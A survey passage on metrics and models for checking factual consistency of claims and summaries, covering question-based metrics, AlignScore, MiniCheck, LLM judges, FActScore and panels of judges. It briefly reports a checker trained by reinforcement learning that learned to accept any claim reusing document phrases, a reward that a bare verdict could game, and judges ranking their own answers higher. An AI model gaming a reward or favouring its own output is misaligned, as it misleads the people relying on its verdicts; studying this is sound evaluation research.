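QuestEval reaches 72.6. It adds a second set of questions, generated from the source and answered from the claim, to test whether the claim covers the important content. The final score combines the two parts, precision and recall, in the same way as F1 (*QuestEval*, 2021).

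A good summary needs to cover its source, but a FEVER claim contains only one fact from its evidence. A fully supported claim with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 would get a harmonic mean of 0.33. QuestEval weights source questions by importance, which reduces the penalty for omissions, but they still lower a score that should depend only on whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Which step matters most

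Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested the components of a question-based metric one at a time. They worked with six sets of news summaries, found the best combination, and then replaced single parts. The best combination had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the validation data. These were the worst replacements:

| Component | Best choice | Worst replacement | Balanced accuracy after replacement |
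|---|---|---|---|
| Answer spans | Noun phrases | Named entities only | 66.4% |
| Question generation | BART trained on statements turned into questions | A smaller T5 trained on ordinary reading questions | 67.0% |
| Question answering | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7% |
| Answer comparison | A model trained on human ratings of answers | Exact match | 68.4% |
| Unanswerable questions | Discard those the summary can't answer, give 0 to those the source can't answer | Neither | 67.4% |

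The choice of question-answering model made the least difference. Named entities did badly as answer spans, probably because there were only about three per summary, while the other methods found more than ten. The best question generator wrote long, awkward questions that copied much of the summary, such as "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" When given the smoother question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the answering model replied with a less fitting part of the article.

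The answering model should also be able to decline to answer. Otherwise, if a name from the summary appears in the source in a different context, the model may pick that name, and the two answers will match even though the source doesn't support the claim.

On separate test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, ahead of QuestEval at 68.2% and the best NLI metric in the comparison at 75.7%. *TRUE* did not include QAFactEval, so there is no FEVER result to compare with Q²'s 88.4.

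### Combining questions with entailment

Question-based and NLI metrics make partly different mistakes, so averaging their scores can help. *TRUE* combined Q² with its two best NLI metrics, T5-11B trained on ANLI and the average-of-maxima version of SummaC:

| Metrics averaged | AUC on FEVER | Average AUC on nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 88.4 | 80.7 |
| T5-11B | 93.2 | 81.5 |
| T5-11B and Q² | 94.0 | 84.7 |
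| T5-11B and SummaC | 94.6 | 83.8 |
| All three | 94.7 | 86.0 |

Adding Q²'s generated questions to the two NLI metrics raises the FEVER score only from 94.6 to 94.7. This combination includes SummaC, whose model was trained on some FEVER examples. Combining T5-11B with Q² avoids that overlap and scores 0.8 points higher than T5-11B alone.

The benefit is larger on DialFact, a set of dialogue claims checked against Wikipedia, where adding Q² raised T5-11B's AUC from 77.7 to 89.4. Most of the improvement from combining all three metrics comes from examples where only one metric is wrong. Two of the three metrics were right in 85.2% of the examples that the combination got right but at least one metric got wrong.

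Q² can miss an error because it averages the scores of its questions. In one news example from *TRUE*, French police had questioned the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. A summary said that the claims were about her working illegally. Most of Q²'s questions had the same answer in both texts, so the one false detail had little effect on the average. If four out of five answers matched, for instance, the summary would score 0.8. Using the lowest score instead would catch the error, provided that a question asks about the false detail and the comparison recognizes the difference.

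All three metrics gave misleading scores to a chatbot's sentence about stamp collecting. The sentence described "philately" as a French word coined by George Herpin. According to the source, "philately" is the English version of the French word "philatélie", which Georges Herpin coined. Almost everything in the sentence also appears in the source, but "French" is attached to the wrong word. A question about who coined the word would have the answer Herpin in both texts, so even the lowest score might not reveal the mistake.

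Such errors are easier to detect in FEVER claims. A claim has about eight words and states one fact, so it produces few questions, and a wrong detail is likely to affect a large share of them. This probably helps explain why Q² does better on FEVER than it does on average across datasets.

### What the metrics are used for now

BERTScore is still used to compare generated text with a trusted reference, as Zhang and colleagues designed it to do. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) applies it to text about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to descriptions of traffic scenes. *COMPASS* (2026) uses it as one of the metrics for a system of AI agents. A high score is evidence of similar content, but a wrong pollution figure or street name would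 hardly lower it.

QuestEval is still useful for summarization, where coverage matters as well as consistency. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarization in low-resource languages, describes it as an evaluation framework alongside QAGS, an earlier question-based metric.

For measuring consistency, these metrics now serve mainly as baselines for newer ones. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) compared them on a benchmark that it counts as 22 datasets, including summaries, dialogue and answers with citations. The average AUC was 61.3 for BERTScore, 62.6 for BARTScore and 66.1 for QuestEval. Two trained checkers scored higher, with 73.1 for the larger version of AlignScore and 76.7 for MiniCheck. On REVEAL, whose short reasoning steps and Wikipedia passages are closer to FEVER, QuestEval scored 84.9 and MiniCheck, which does not generate questions, scored 93.9.

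## Small models trained to check claims

Since 2023, researchers have narrowed the gap between NLI models and GPT-4 on model-written text by training small models specifically to check claims. AlignScore was trained on millions of existing examples, while MiniCheck was trained on 35,000, of which 14,000 were synthetic.

### AlignScore: one function from seven tasks

Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AlignScore*, blame the weaknesses of earlier metrics on narrow training data. They looked for a relation that many language tasks have in common and called it alignment. A text *b* aligns with a text *a* if *a* contains all the information in *b* and the two do not conflict. They converted 15 datasets from seven tasks into pairs of texts:

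| Task | Text *a* | Text *b* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Premise | Hypothesis | Mostly aligned, contradictory or neutral |
| Fact verification (FEVER, VitaminC) | Evidence | Claim | Aligned, contradictory or neutral |
| Paraphrase | Sentence | Reworded sentence | Yes or no |
| Sentence similarity | Sentence | Another sentence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Question answering | Passage | Question and answer merged into a statement | Yes or no |
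| Information retrieval | Document | Query and answer merged into a statement | Yes or no |
| Summarization | Document | Summary | Yes or no |

Zha and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa three output layers, one for each kind of label, because reducing every label to yes or no would have discarded information. They trained the layers together by minimizing the sum of their errors. The training set had 4.7 million examples, with at most 500,000 from each dataset. The finished metric uses only the three-way output, which worked better than the other two, and takes the probability of "aligned" as its score.

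RoBERTa can read no more than 512 tokens at once. AlignScore therefore splits the grounding text into chunks of about 350 tokens, always at the end of a sentence, and splits the claim into sentences. It scores each claim sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score and averages the results:

$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{i}\;p_{\text{aligned}}(D_i, c_j)$$

Here $D_i$ is a chunk of the grounding text and $c_j$ is one of the *N* sentences in the claim. The formula matches SummaC's average of maxima except that $D_i$ is a long passage instead of a single sentence, so evidence from neighbouring sentences stays together. Chunks worked better than single sentences or whole documents, which the model may have to truncate. But if the evidence is split between two chunks, the model never scores a claim sentence against all of it at once.

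The evidence for a typical FEVER claim fits into one chunk, so the score is a single probability.

On six sets of news summaries, the larger version of AlignScore, with 355 million parameters, had an average AUC of 88.6, compared with 83.8 for QAFactEval and 81.0 for the learned version of SummaC. A high score on FEVER would be weaker evidence, because AlignScore's training data includes about 208,000 FEVER examples.

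### How MiniCheck's training examples are made

According to *MiniCheck*, NLI datasets lack claims that contain several facts and require evidence from several sentences, and the labelled collections of real errors are mostly needed for testing. Tang and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to construct examples in such a way that the construction of each example determines its label.

The first procedure, claim-to-document generation, starts from a claim written by a person:

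1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences in its own words but does not state the conclusions. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences left out. It then checks whether the affected fact still follows from the other sentence of its pair and the claim's remaining facts. If it does not, the document becomes an unsupported example.
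5. Tang and colleagues merge the atomic facts in every possible combination into shorter claims and pair these with the documents.

Here is an invented illustration. The claim is "Aristotle spent time in Athens and taught Alexander the Great", which contains two facts where a typical FEVER claim would have one:

| Atomic fact | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens | Aristotle studied at Plato's Academy. | Plato's Academy was in Athens. |
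| Aristotle taught Alexander the Great | Aristotle tutored the son of Philip II of Macedon. | Philip II's son became known as Alexander the Great. |

The full document conveys all four sentences. A second document leaves out the Academy's location, which changes two of the labels:

| Claim | Full document | Document without the Academy's location |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens | Supported | Unsupported |
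| Aristotle taught Alexander the Great | Supported | Supported |
| Aristotle spent time in Athens and taught Alexander the Great | Supported | Unsupported |

If all four possible omissions pass the check in step 4, this one claim produces 15 examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. Every version of the claim occurs with both labels, so a model can't learn to predict the label from the claim alone. The two documents also share most of their words, so word overlap is a poor guide to the label. However, when the missing fact is as well known as the Academy's location, GPT-4 might supply it from memory in step 4 and reject a good example.

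Documents made this way are artificial, so the second procedure, document-to-claim generation, starts from real text. Tang and colleagues divide a document into three chunks and have GPT-4 summarize each in one sentence. They split each summary sentence into atomic facts and recombine these into claims as before. They delete one sentence at a time from the chunk and check which facts the remaining text still supports. A claim counts as supported only if all its facts are. They also pair each summary sentence with the other two chunks, which may repeat some of the summary's content in different words.

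Tang and colleagues combined the resulting 14,000 artificial examples with 21,000 from ANLI that earlier models had misclassified. They trained Flan-T5 on both sets to produce MiniCheck-FT5. They also trained AlignScore further on the artificial examples alone.

### The 2024 results on LLM-AggreFact

Tang and colleagues tested these models on the ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact. Four contain summaries of news articles, interviews or meetings. Most of the others contain sentences from answers by language models and search engines, checked against retrieved documents. WiCE, the only dataset with human-written claims, pairs Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources. Unlike in FEVER, no one planted errors in the claims. Every checker must use the same threshold on all ten datasets.

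These were some of the results in 2024, with balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets:

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples for checking | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | None | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Undisclosed | None | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore with further training | 355 million | 4.7 million and 14,000 | 72.7% | $0.20 |
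| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| T5-11B trained on several NLI datasets | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |

The two AlignScore rows give the clearest evidence that the artificial data helps, because the model is otherwise the same. Adding 14,000 artificial examples to its 4.7 million training examples raised its score by 2.3 points.

MiniCheck-FT5 scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The costs for the small models are based on computing time at $0.80 an hour, so MiniCheck-FT5 needed about 18 minutes for the whole test. A single answer can require many checks. Tang and colleagues estimate that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts. Comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks, which at the average prices in this test would cost $1.07 to $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a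 cent with MiniCheck-FT5.

The near-tie does not hold on every dataset. MiniCheck-FT5 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 on ClaimVerify, which contains answers from search engines, but eight points lower on WiCE.

### Splitting claims before checking them

MiniCheck-FT5 checks a whole sentence at once. Tang and colleagues also tested splitting each sentence into atomic facts, checking each fact and accepting the sentence only if all of them passed. On the nine datasets whose claims were not already atomic facts, splitting raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. As with SummaC's minimum, each extra check is another chance to reject a supported claim, which can cancel the benefit of catching more errors. Splitting also doubled the cost of using GPT-4, from $107 to $212.

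Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) later got much the same result in *FaithLens*, where they used GPT-4.1 to split the claims and compared ten checkers, from AlignScore to GPT-5.2. Splitting changed the checkers' scores by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. Rewriting claims so that they made sense on their own did not help either. Tang and colleagues still expect such rewriting to be useful when a system has to search for evidence, because searching for a pronoun such as "he" finds little.

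Splitting may be more useful when the "claim" is a whole paragraph. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that breaks claims into parts and gives each part to several models. On summaries of CNN articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for one of its models reading each summary whole. It correctly judged 15 summaries that this model got wrong. An analysis by AI agents, which no person checked, attributed 8 of those to reading the summary one sentence at a time. On WiCE, the system accepted 71% of the supported claims, while the same model on its own accepted 88%. Many of the system's errors came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or insisting on a trivial detail.

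### Larger checkers and checkers that reason

Later in 2024, Bespoke Labs trained a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on artificial examples written by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* credits the model's success to a proprietary process for selecting the data. By then the benchmark had gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which consists of answers and other texts written from supplied documents. The new model averaged 77.4%, ahead of every general language model on the leaderboard. Its scores on individual datasets range from 59.2% on ExpertQA to 88.0% on REVEAL, according to *HalluGuard* (2025). Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives its response time as about 200 milliseconds. The model can also read longer documents in one piece, whereas MiniCheck-FT5 has to split them into chunks of about 500 tokens (Godbole and Jia,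 2025, *Verify with Caution*).

None of these models explains its verdict. Newer ones write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so a user can inspect it. In an example from IBM's documentation, Jonas Mekas, according to the source, first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* in July 1964 and was born on December 24, 1922. The claim gives his date of birth as the date of the screening. IBM's checker, Granite Guardian, quotes the relevant sentences, explains the mix-up and marks the date as wrong. This is close to a FEVER error, with one detail changed and every word of the false date present in the source.

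It is less clear how much reasoning improves accuracy. Granite Guardian can run with or without it, which allows a direct comparison. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) reports an average of 76.4% on LLM-AggreFact with reasoning and 76.0% without. The previous version, 3.3, also gained only 0.4 points.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, report a far larger effect in a model with only 1 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning and a verdict for each of the 30,400 examples in LLM-AggreFact's development set. They kept the 24,100 examples whose verdict matched the human label and trained Google's Gemma 3 1B to produce both parts:

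| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, direct answer | 55.7% |
| No training, asked to reason | 51.4% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5% |
| Trained on reasoning and verdicts | 78.1% |

Training on reasoning appears to add 20.6 points, but the verdict-only version used for comparison is suspiciously weak. That version gained less than two points from 24,100 labelled examples, while MiniCheck-FT5, which is smaller and writes no reasoning, reached 74.7% on ten of the eleven datasets. The verdict-only version also scored 21.7% on SciFact, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than a lack of reasoning probably went wrong. ThinknCheck's 78.1% is not directly comparable with MiniCheck's scores either, because ThinknCheck trained on examples from the same datasets as the test. On SciFact, which was new to it, ThinknCheck scored 64.7%, compared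 with 50.0% for the 7B MiniCheck.

ThinknCheck was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. It tended to accept claims based on shared wording when its reasoning was very short, and it rejected too many claims when its reasoning was very long. Harder examples also lead to longer reasoning, so length itself may not be the cause of these errors.

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training favours those that earn a reward. Rewarding correct verdicts and the right format lowered the trained model's score from 78.1% to 74.2%. The model increasingly accepted any claim that reused phrases from the document, the same weakness that makes n-gram metrics fail on FEVER.

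Si and colleagues had more success using reinforcement learning to train FaithLens, a checker based on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They began with 52,000 public training examples, previously used for the checker FactCG, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for some of them. They then discarded examples with a wrong verdict, an unhelpful explanation or little value for training on other kinds of claim, which left 28,000. During reinforcement learning, FaithLens earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format and one if its explanation led a copy of Llama 3.1 8B without this training to the correct verdict. The last reward encourages clear explanations, but an explanation that simply states the verdict could also earn it.

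FaithLens has a macro F1 of 86.4 on cleaned versions of LLM-AggreFact and the multi-hop benchmark Hover. It scores 82.6 without the reinforcement learning and 81.2 without the filtering. GPT-5.2 scores 86.1 and the 7B MiniCheck scores 80.7. With about 1,200 test examples, the 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is well within the margin of error, but FaithLens cost $0.10 to run and GPT-5.2 cost $15.30.

FaithLens's lead over some other general models depends on who ran the test. Si and colleagues' scores for OpenAI's o1 average 76.5 on the eleven cleaned LLM-AggreFact datasets, about 10 points below FaithLens. Seo and colleagues, who cleaned the data, report scores for o1 that average 84.4, which would cut the gap to about 2 points. The two groups' scores for MiniCheck differ far less, so the difference in o1's scores may come from the prompts given to general models.

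### The leaderboard in November 2026

The top of the leaderboard now belongs to decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson list the six highest averages as of November 15, 2026:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
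| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | Not given | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not given | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% |

GauntletScore also reached 79.5%, using two commercial decision models and a general language model without training any of them. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the system, calculate a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. Most of the differences at the top of the table are small enough to fall within that interval. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

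The best average has risen by only about two points since the 7B MiniCheck of 2024, but the longer-term change varies greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | T5-11B trained on NLI | MiniCheck-FT5 | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (reasoning steps and Wikipedia passages) | 87.2% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences and cited sources) | 55.3% | 72.2% | 87.1% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 61.8% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
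| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 54.6% | 69.9% | 67.6% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 55.6% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

On REVEAL, the dataset most like FEVER, a 2022 NLI model already scored within two points of the current leader. Specialized training has helped much more with longer claims and sources. Scores on ExpertQA have hardly changed, and disputed labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues found an unusually large share of ambiguous examples in that dataset.

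Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to how many warnings will be false. RAGTruth's test set has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. One of the decision models in GauntletScore catches 78.9% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 7.3% of the supported ones, which gives about 1,000 correct warnings and 1,100 false ones. The full GauntletScore system has a higher balanced accuracy on this dataset, 87.8% against 85.8%, and catches about 150 more unsupported claims, but it gives nearly 1,200 more false warnings.

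## Large language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted for a verdict. It needs no training for the task, and a developer can change what counts as support by rewriting the instructions. But the results depend on those instructions, which may be why Si et al. and Seo et al. reported such different scores for o1.

### From prompt to verdict

FActScore, a pipeline for checking long answers, uses one of the shortest prompts. Min and colleagues give the model some Wikipedia passages, one atomic fact and the question "True or False?" If they can see the model's next-word probabilities, they take the more probable of the two words. For models that return only text, such as ChatGPT at the time, a program searches the reply for "True" or "False".

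The probabilities can also provide a graded score:

$$M(D, c) = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Unlike bare verdicts, graded scores let a developer calculate an AUC or move the threshold. A developer who can't see the probabilities can ask the model for a rating, or ask the same question several times and use the share of "True" replies.

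Seo and colleagues use a longer prompt in the style of SAFE, another pipeline for long answers. The model has to summarize the document, reason step by step, restate the claim and put its verdict in square brackets for a program to extract. The verdict can be attributable, not attributable or contradictory, and the program merges the last two. A person can read the reasoning to see why the model rejected a claim. But the program reads only the verdict, so it misses cases where the verdict doesn't match the reasoning, as with the claim about Labor Day.

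The prompt also sets the standard of support. The SAFE-style prompt requires the document to strongly imply the claim, but not to state it explicitly. This leaves room for interpretation, as in one of the examples that Seo and colleagues classed as ambiguous. A betting company had deleted an offensive tweet, and its spokesperson said that the tweet was a joke and "no offense was meant". OpenAI's o3-mini accepted a summary saying that the company apologized. It might have rejected the same summary if the prompt had required explicit support.

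Small models can be especially sensitive to the prompt. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* tried several prompts with each judge. On one of its three sets of answers, changing the prompt shifted Gemma-2-9B's score more than three times as much as Claude Opus 4.7's.

### Scoring a long answer fact by fact

A single verdict on a long answer hides how much of it is wrong. FActScore therefore works in four steps:

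1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts.
2. A search component retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact.
3. The judge decides whether the passages support the fact.
4. The score is the share of facts that the judge accepts.

For an answer *y* with the set of atomic facts $A_y$,

$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbb{1}(a \text{ is supported})$$

A language model's score is the average score of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

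Suppose an answer has ten facts, of which seven are supported. A perfect judge gives it 70%. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the other three, the score rises to 80%. If it also wrongly rejects one of the seven, the score returns to 70%, although two verdicts are now wrong. More generally, if a judge accepts a share *t* of the supported facts and a share *f* of the unsupported ones, and the true score is *p*, the expected score is

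$$m = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, a true score of 70% becomes 69%, and a true score of 90% becomes 83%. The judge's errors shrink the difference between the two scores from 20 points to 14.

The original tests show how easily such errors cancel out. Min and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones for biographies by three systems:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
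|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 7B with retrieved passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama 7B with passages and a word-probability check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

In the fourth row, a fact also had to pass a check of how probable its words were according to a second model. Min and colleagues say their estimator's error is below two points, but no single row has an error that low for all three systems. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, random guessing came closer to the human score than Llama with retrieved passages did. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its mistakes added up. Llama with the extra check was more evenly split between accepting unsupported facts and rejecting supported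 ones. Min and colleagues recommend running both judges on a new system and reporting how well they agree.

FActScore measures only precision. A model can raise its score by writing less, and an answer with two supported facts gets 100%. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024, changes both the source of evidence and the score. According to *DeepFact* (2026), it sends a series of queries to Google for each fact and judges support from the snippets that come back. Its score, F1@K, adds a target number of facts, *K*. If *S* is the number of supported facts and *P* the precision,

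$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

With *K* = 10, the answer with two supported facts gets 33%, and an answer with eight supported facts out of ten gets 80%. With *K* = 64, the second answer gets only 22%. Scores for real models also depend on *K*. *HalluLens* quotes scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with a target of *K* = 64 facts and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with *K* = 64.

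The choice of source can affect counts of unsupported facts more than counts of supported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. One likely reason is that a detail missing from Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere on the web.

Later pipelines change individual steps. VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, and FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again after each search. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives partial credit. It treats "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as one core fact with two qualifiers, so a wrong year loses a third of the credit instead of all of it. On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to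 0.91, depending on which of five recent open-weight models was used, but still differed from them by an average of about eight points per biography.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A developer can also show the judge how to handle difficult cases. Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples, three for each label, with reasoning that they had drafted with language models and then corrected. They added the same nine to the prompts of 12 models and tested them on ClearFacts, their cleaned benchmark. Eleven of the 12 improved. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

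| Model | No examples | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The 7B MiniCheck, which takes no examples, scored 81.2. With examples, every model in the table except the smallest did better.

The choice of examples made little difference. With four other sets of nine, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4. But the gain may not come from the examples alone, because the instructions changed too. Under the prompt without examples, the model can accept anything that the document strongly implies, while under the prompt with examples, it must reject a claim if any of its information is missing. The models became stricter with the second prompt. For example, the share of claims ambiguous for lack of context that o1 accepted fell from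 87% to 60%. Testing the stricter instructions without examples would show how much of the gain comes from each change.

Examples can also lower a model's score when they don't resemble the claims it is judging. On CoverBench, o1's score fell from 81.9 to 78.5 when it was given nine examples. Seo and colleagues suggest that so few examples cannot cover the benchmark's range of tables and other formats.

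These models are now several generations old. The present state on ClearFacts, at least for open-weight models, comes from Liu and colleagues, who also put worked examples in the prompt. Their F1 scores are averages of two runs:

| Method | Qwen3.5 397B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, with examples | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Split with TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Split with VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
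| Split into simple triples (RefChecker) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Open models have nearly caught up with o1, but the best score is no higher than in 2025. GPT-5.2 is in the same range, scoring 86.1 on a similar selection of data, as reported by Si and colleagues. Wrong labels probably hold the scores down. Liu and colleagues read 50 errors that the smaller Qwen model made with TriQua and found that the main causes were flawed or ambiguous labels and excessive strictness. A benchmark with such labels cannot measure how much the newest models have improved.

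Splitting claims into smaller facts lowered the score in every case, even though FActScore and SAFE rely on it. ClearFacts claims are short and come with their evidence, so splitting them doesn't help find evidence, and it adds chances to wrongly reject a claim.

### Larger models, more votes or more roles

A developer with more computing power can use a larger model, run the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on the same evidence. The study used 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. Each claim came with a packet of passages, usually eight, that mixed the annotated evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics. No system could search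 for more evidence.

The procedure with several roles is called a Tribunal. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim and quote the passages. A program checks that the quotations appear in the passages. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support. If the auditor reaches the same conclusion as the proposer, the finding normally counts. The program derives the verdict from the findings that remain. If none remain, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as a verdict of "not enough information".

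| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Claims decided | Share of decisions correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, asked once | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
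| Tribunal with Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

"Decided" means any verdict other than "not enough information". The larger Qwen model was correct on 30 fewer claims than the smaller one, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 15.3). It was slightly more accurate on the claims it decided, but it answered "not enough information" far more often.

One claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and said they received eight months in jail. The passage described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, matching the human label, while the 27B model and Gemma answered that there was not enough information. The larger models were arguably right under a strict definition of consistency, and they followed the prompt more closely, since it asked for evidence of the whole claim.

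The result is only weak evidence that larger models read worse, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine and switched off their reasoning. Under a yes-or-no metric, the larger model's caution on refuted claims would not count as an error, but it would still score lower on supported claims, accepting only 44 of 105 compared with 72 for the smaller model.

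The 9B model judged each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and a vote decided the final answer. Voting gained 3.3 points over a single reading, with an interval of 0.3 to 6.7. This gain is small compared with the effect of passage order, since switching from a single reading to the vote changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of the claims.

The Tribunal scored between 153 and 164 with six assignments of models to roles. It abstained on almost half of the claims and was never right on those with conflicting evidence. Its own rules caused some of the abstentions. For a claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, the passages gave figures of 8.2% to 10.9%. Three single judges refuted the claim, but the Tribunal abstained in all six versions. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe in detail, the auditor agreed with the finding, but a rule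 blocked it because the claim did not specify a year.

The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. When its decisions replaced the single 9B judge's verdicts, and the judge's verdicts stood wherever it abstained, the pair was correct on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote of five, at a similar cost. But the Tribunal also overturned seven of the judge's correct verdicts. The auditor had the most influence on the outcome. Versions with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, compared with 72% to 75% for versions with the same proposers but an auditor of a different size.

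### Panels of judges

A panel combines verdicts from different models instead of running one model several times. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, uses models from four developers (DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba), chosen for performance and cost.

A panel of judges helps more when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If they all fail on the same claims, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

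Judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues measured shared errors with a kappa that is 0 when two judges fail on the same claims only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same claims. It was 0.78 for the 27B Qwen model and Gemma, but only 0.52 for the two Qwen models of different sizes. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Anyone considering a panel can measure this overlap on a labelled sample to find out whether the panel is worth its cost.

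GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's multi-model system, has an average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact about two points higher than either of two component models alone. Nearly half of that gain comes from one dataset, the CNN summaries, where splitting the summary into sentences probably also helped.

### Preference for the judge's own family

Judges may also favour their own text or that of a related model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all eight answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Explicit knowledge of who wrote each answer did not explain the effect.

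The evidence about model families is mixed:

- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that also process images, found a preference in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen models.
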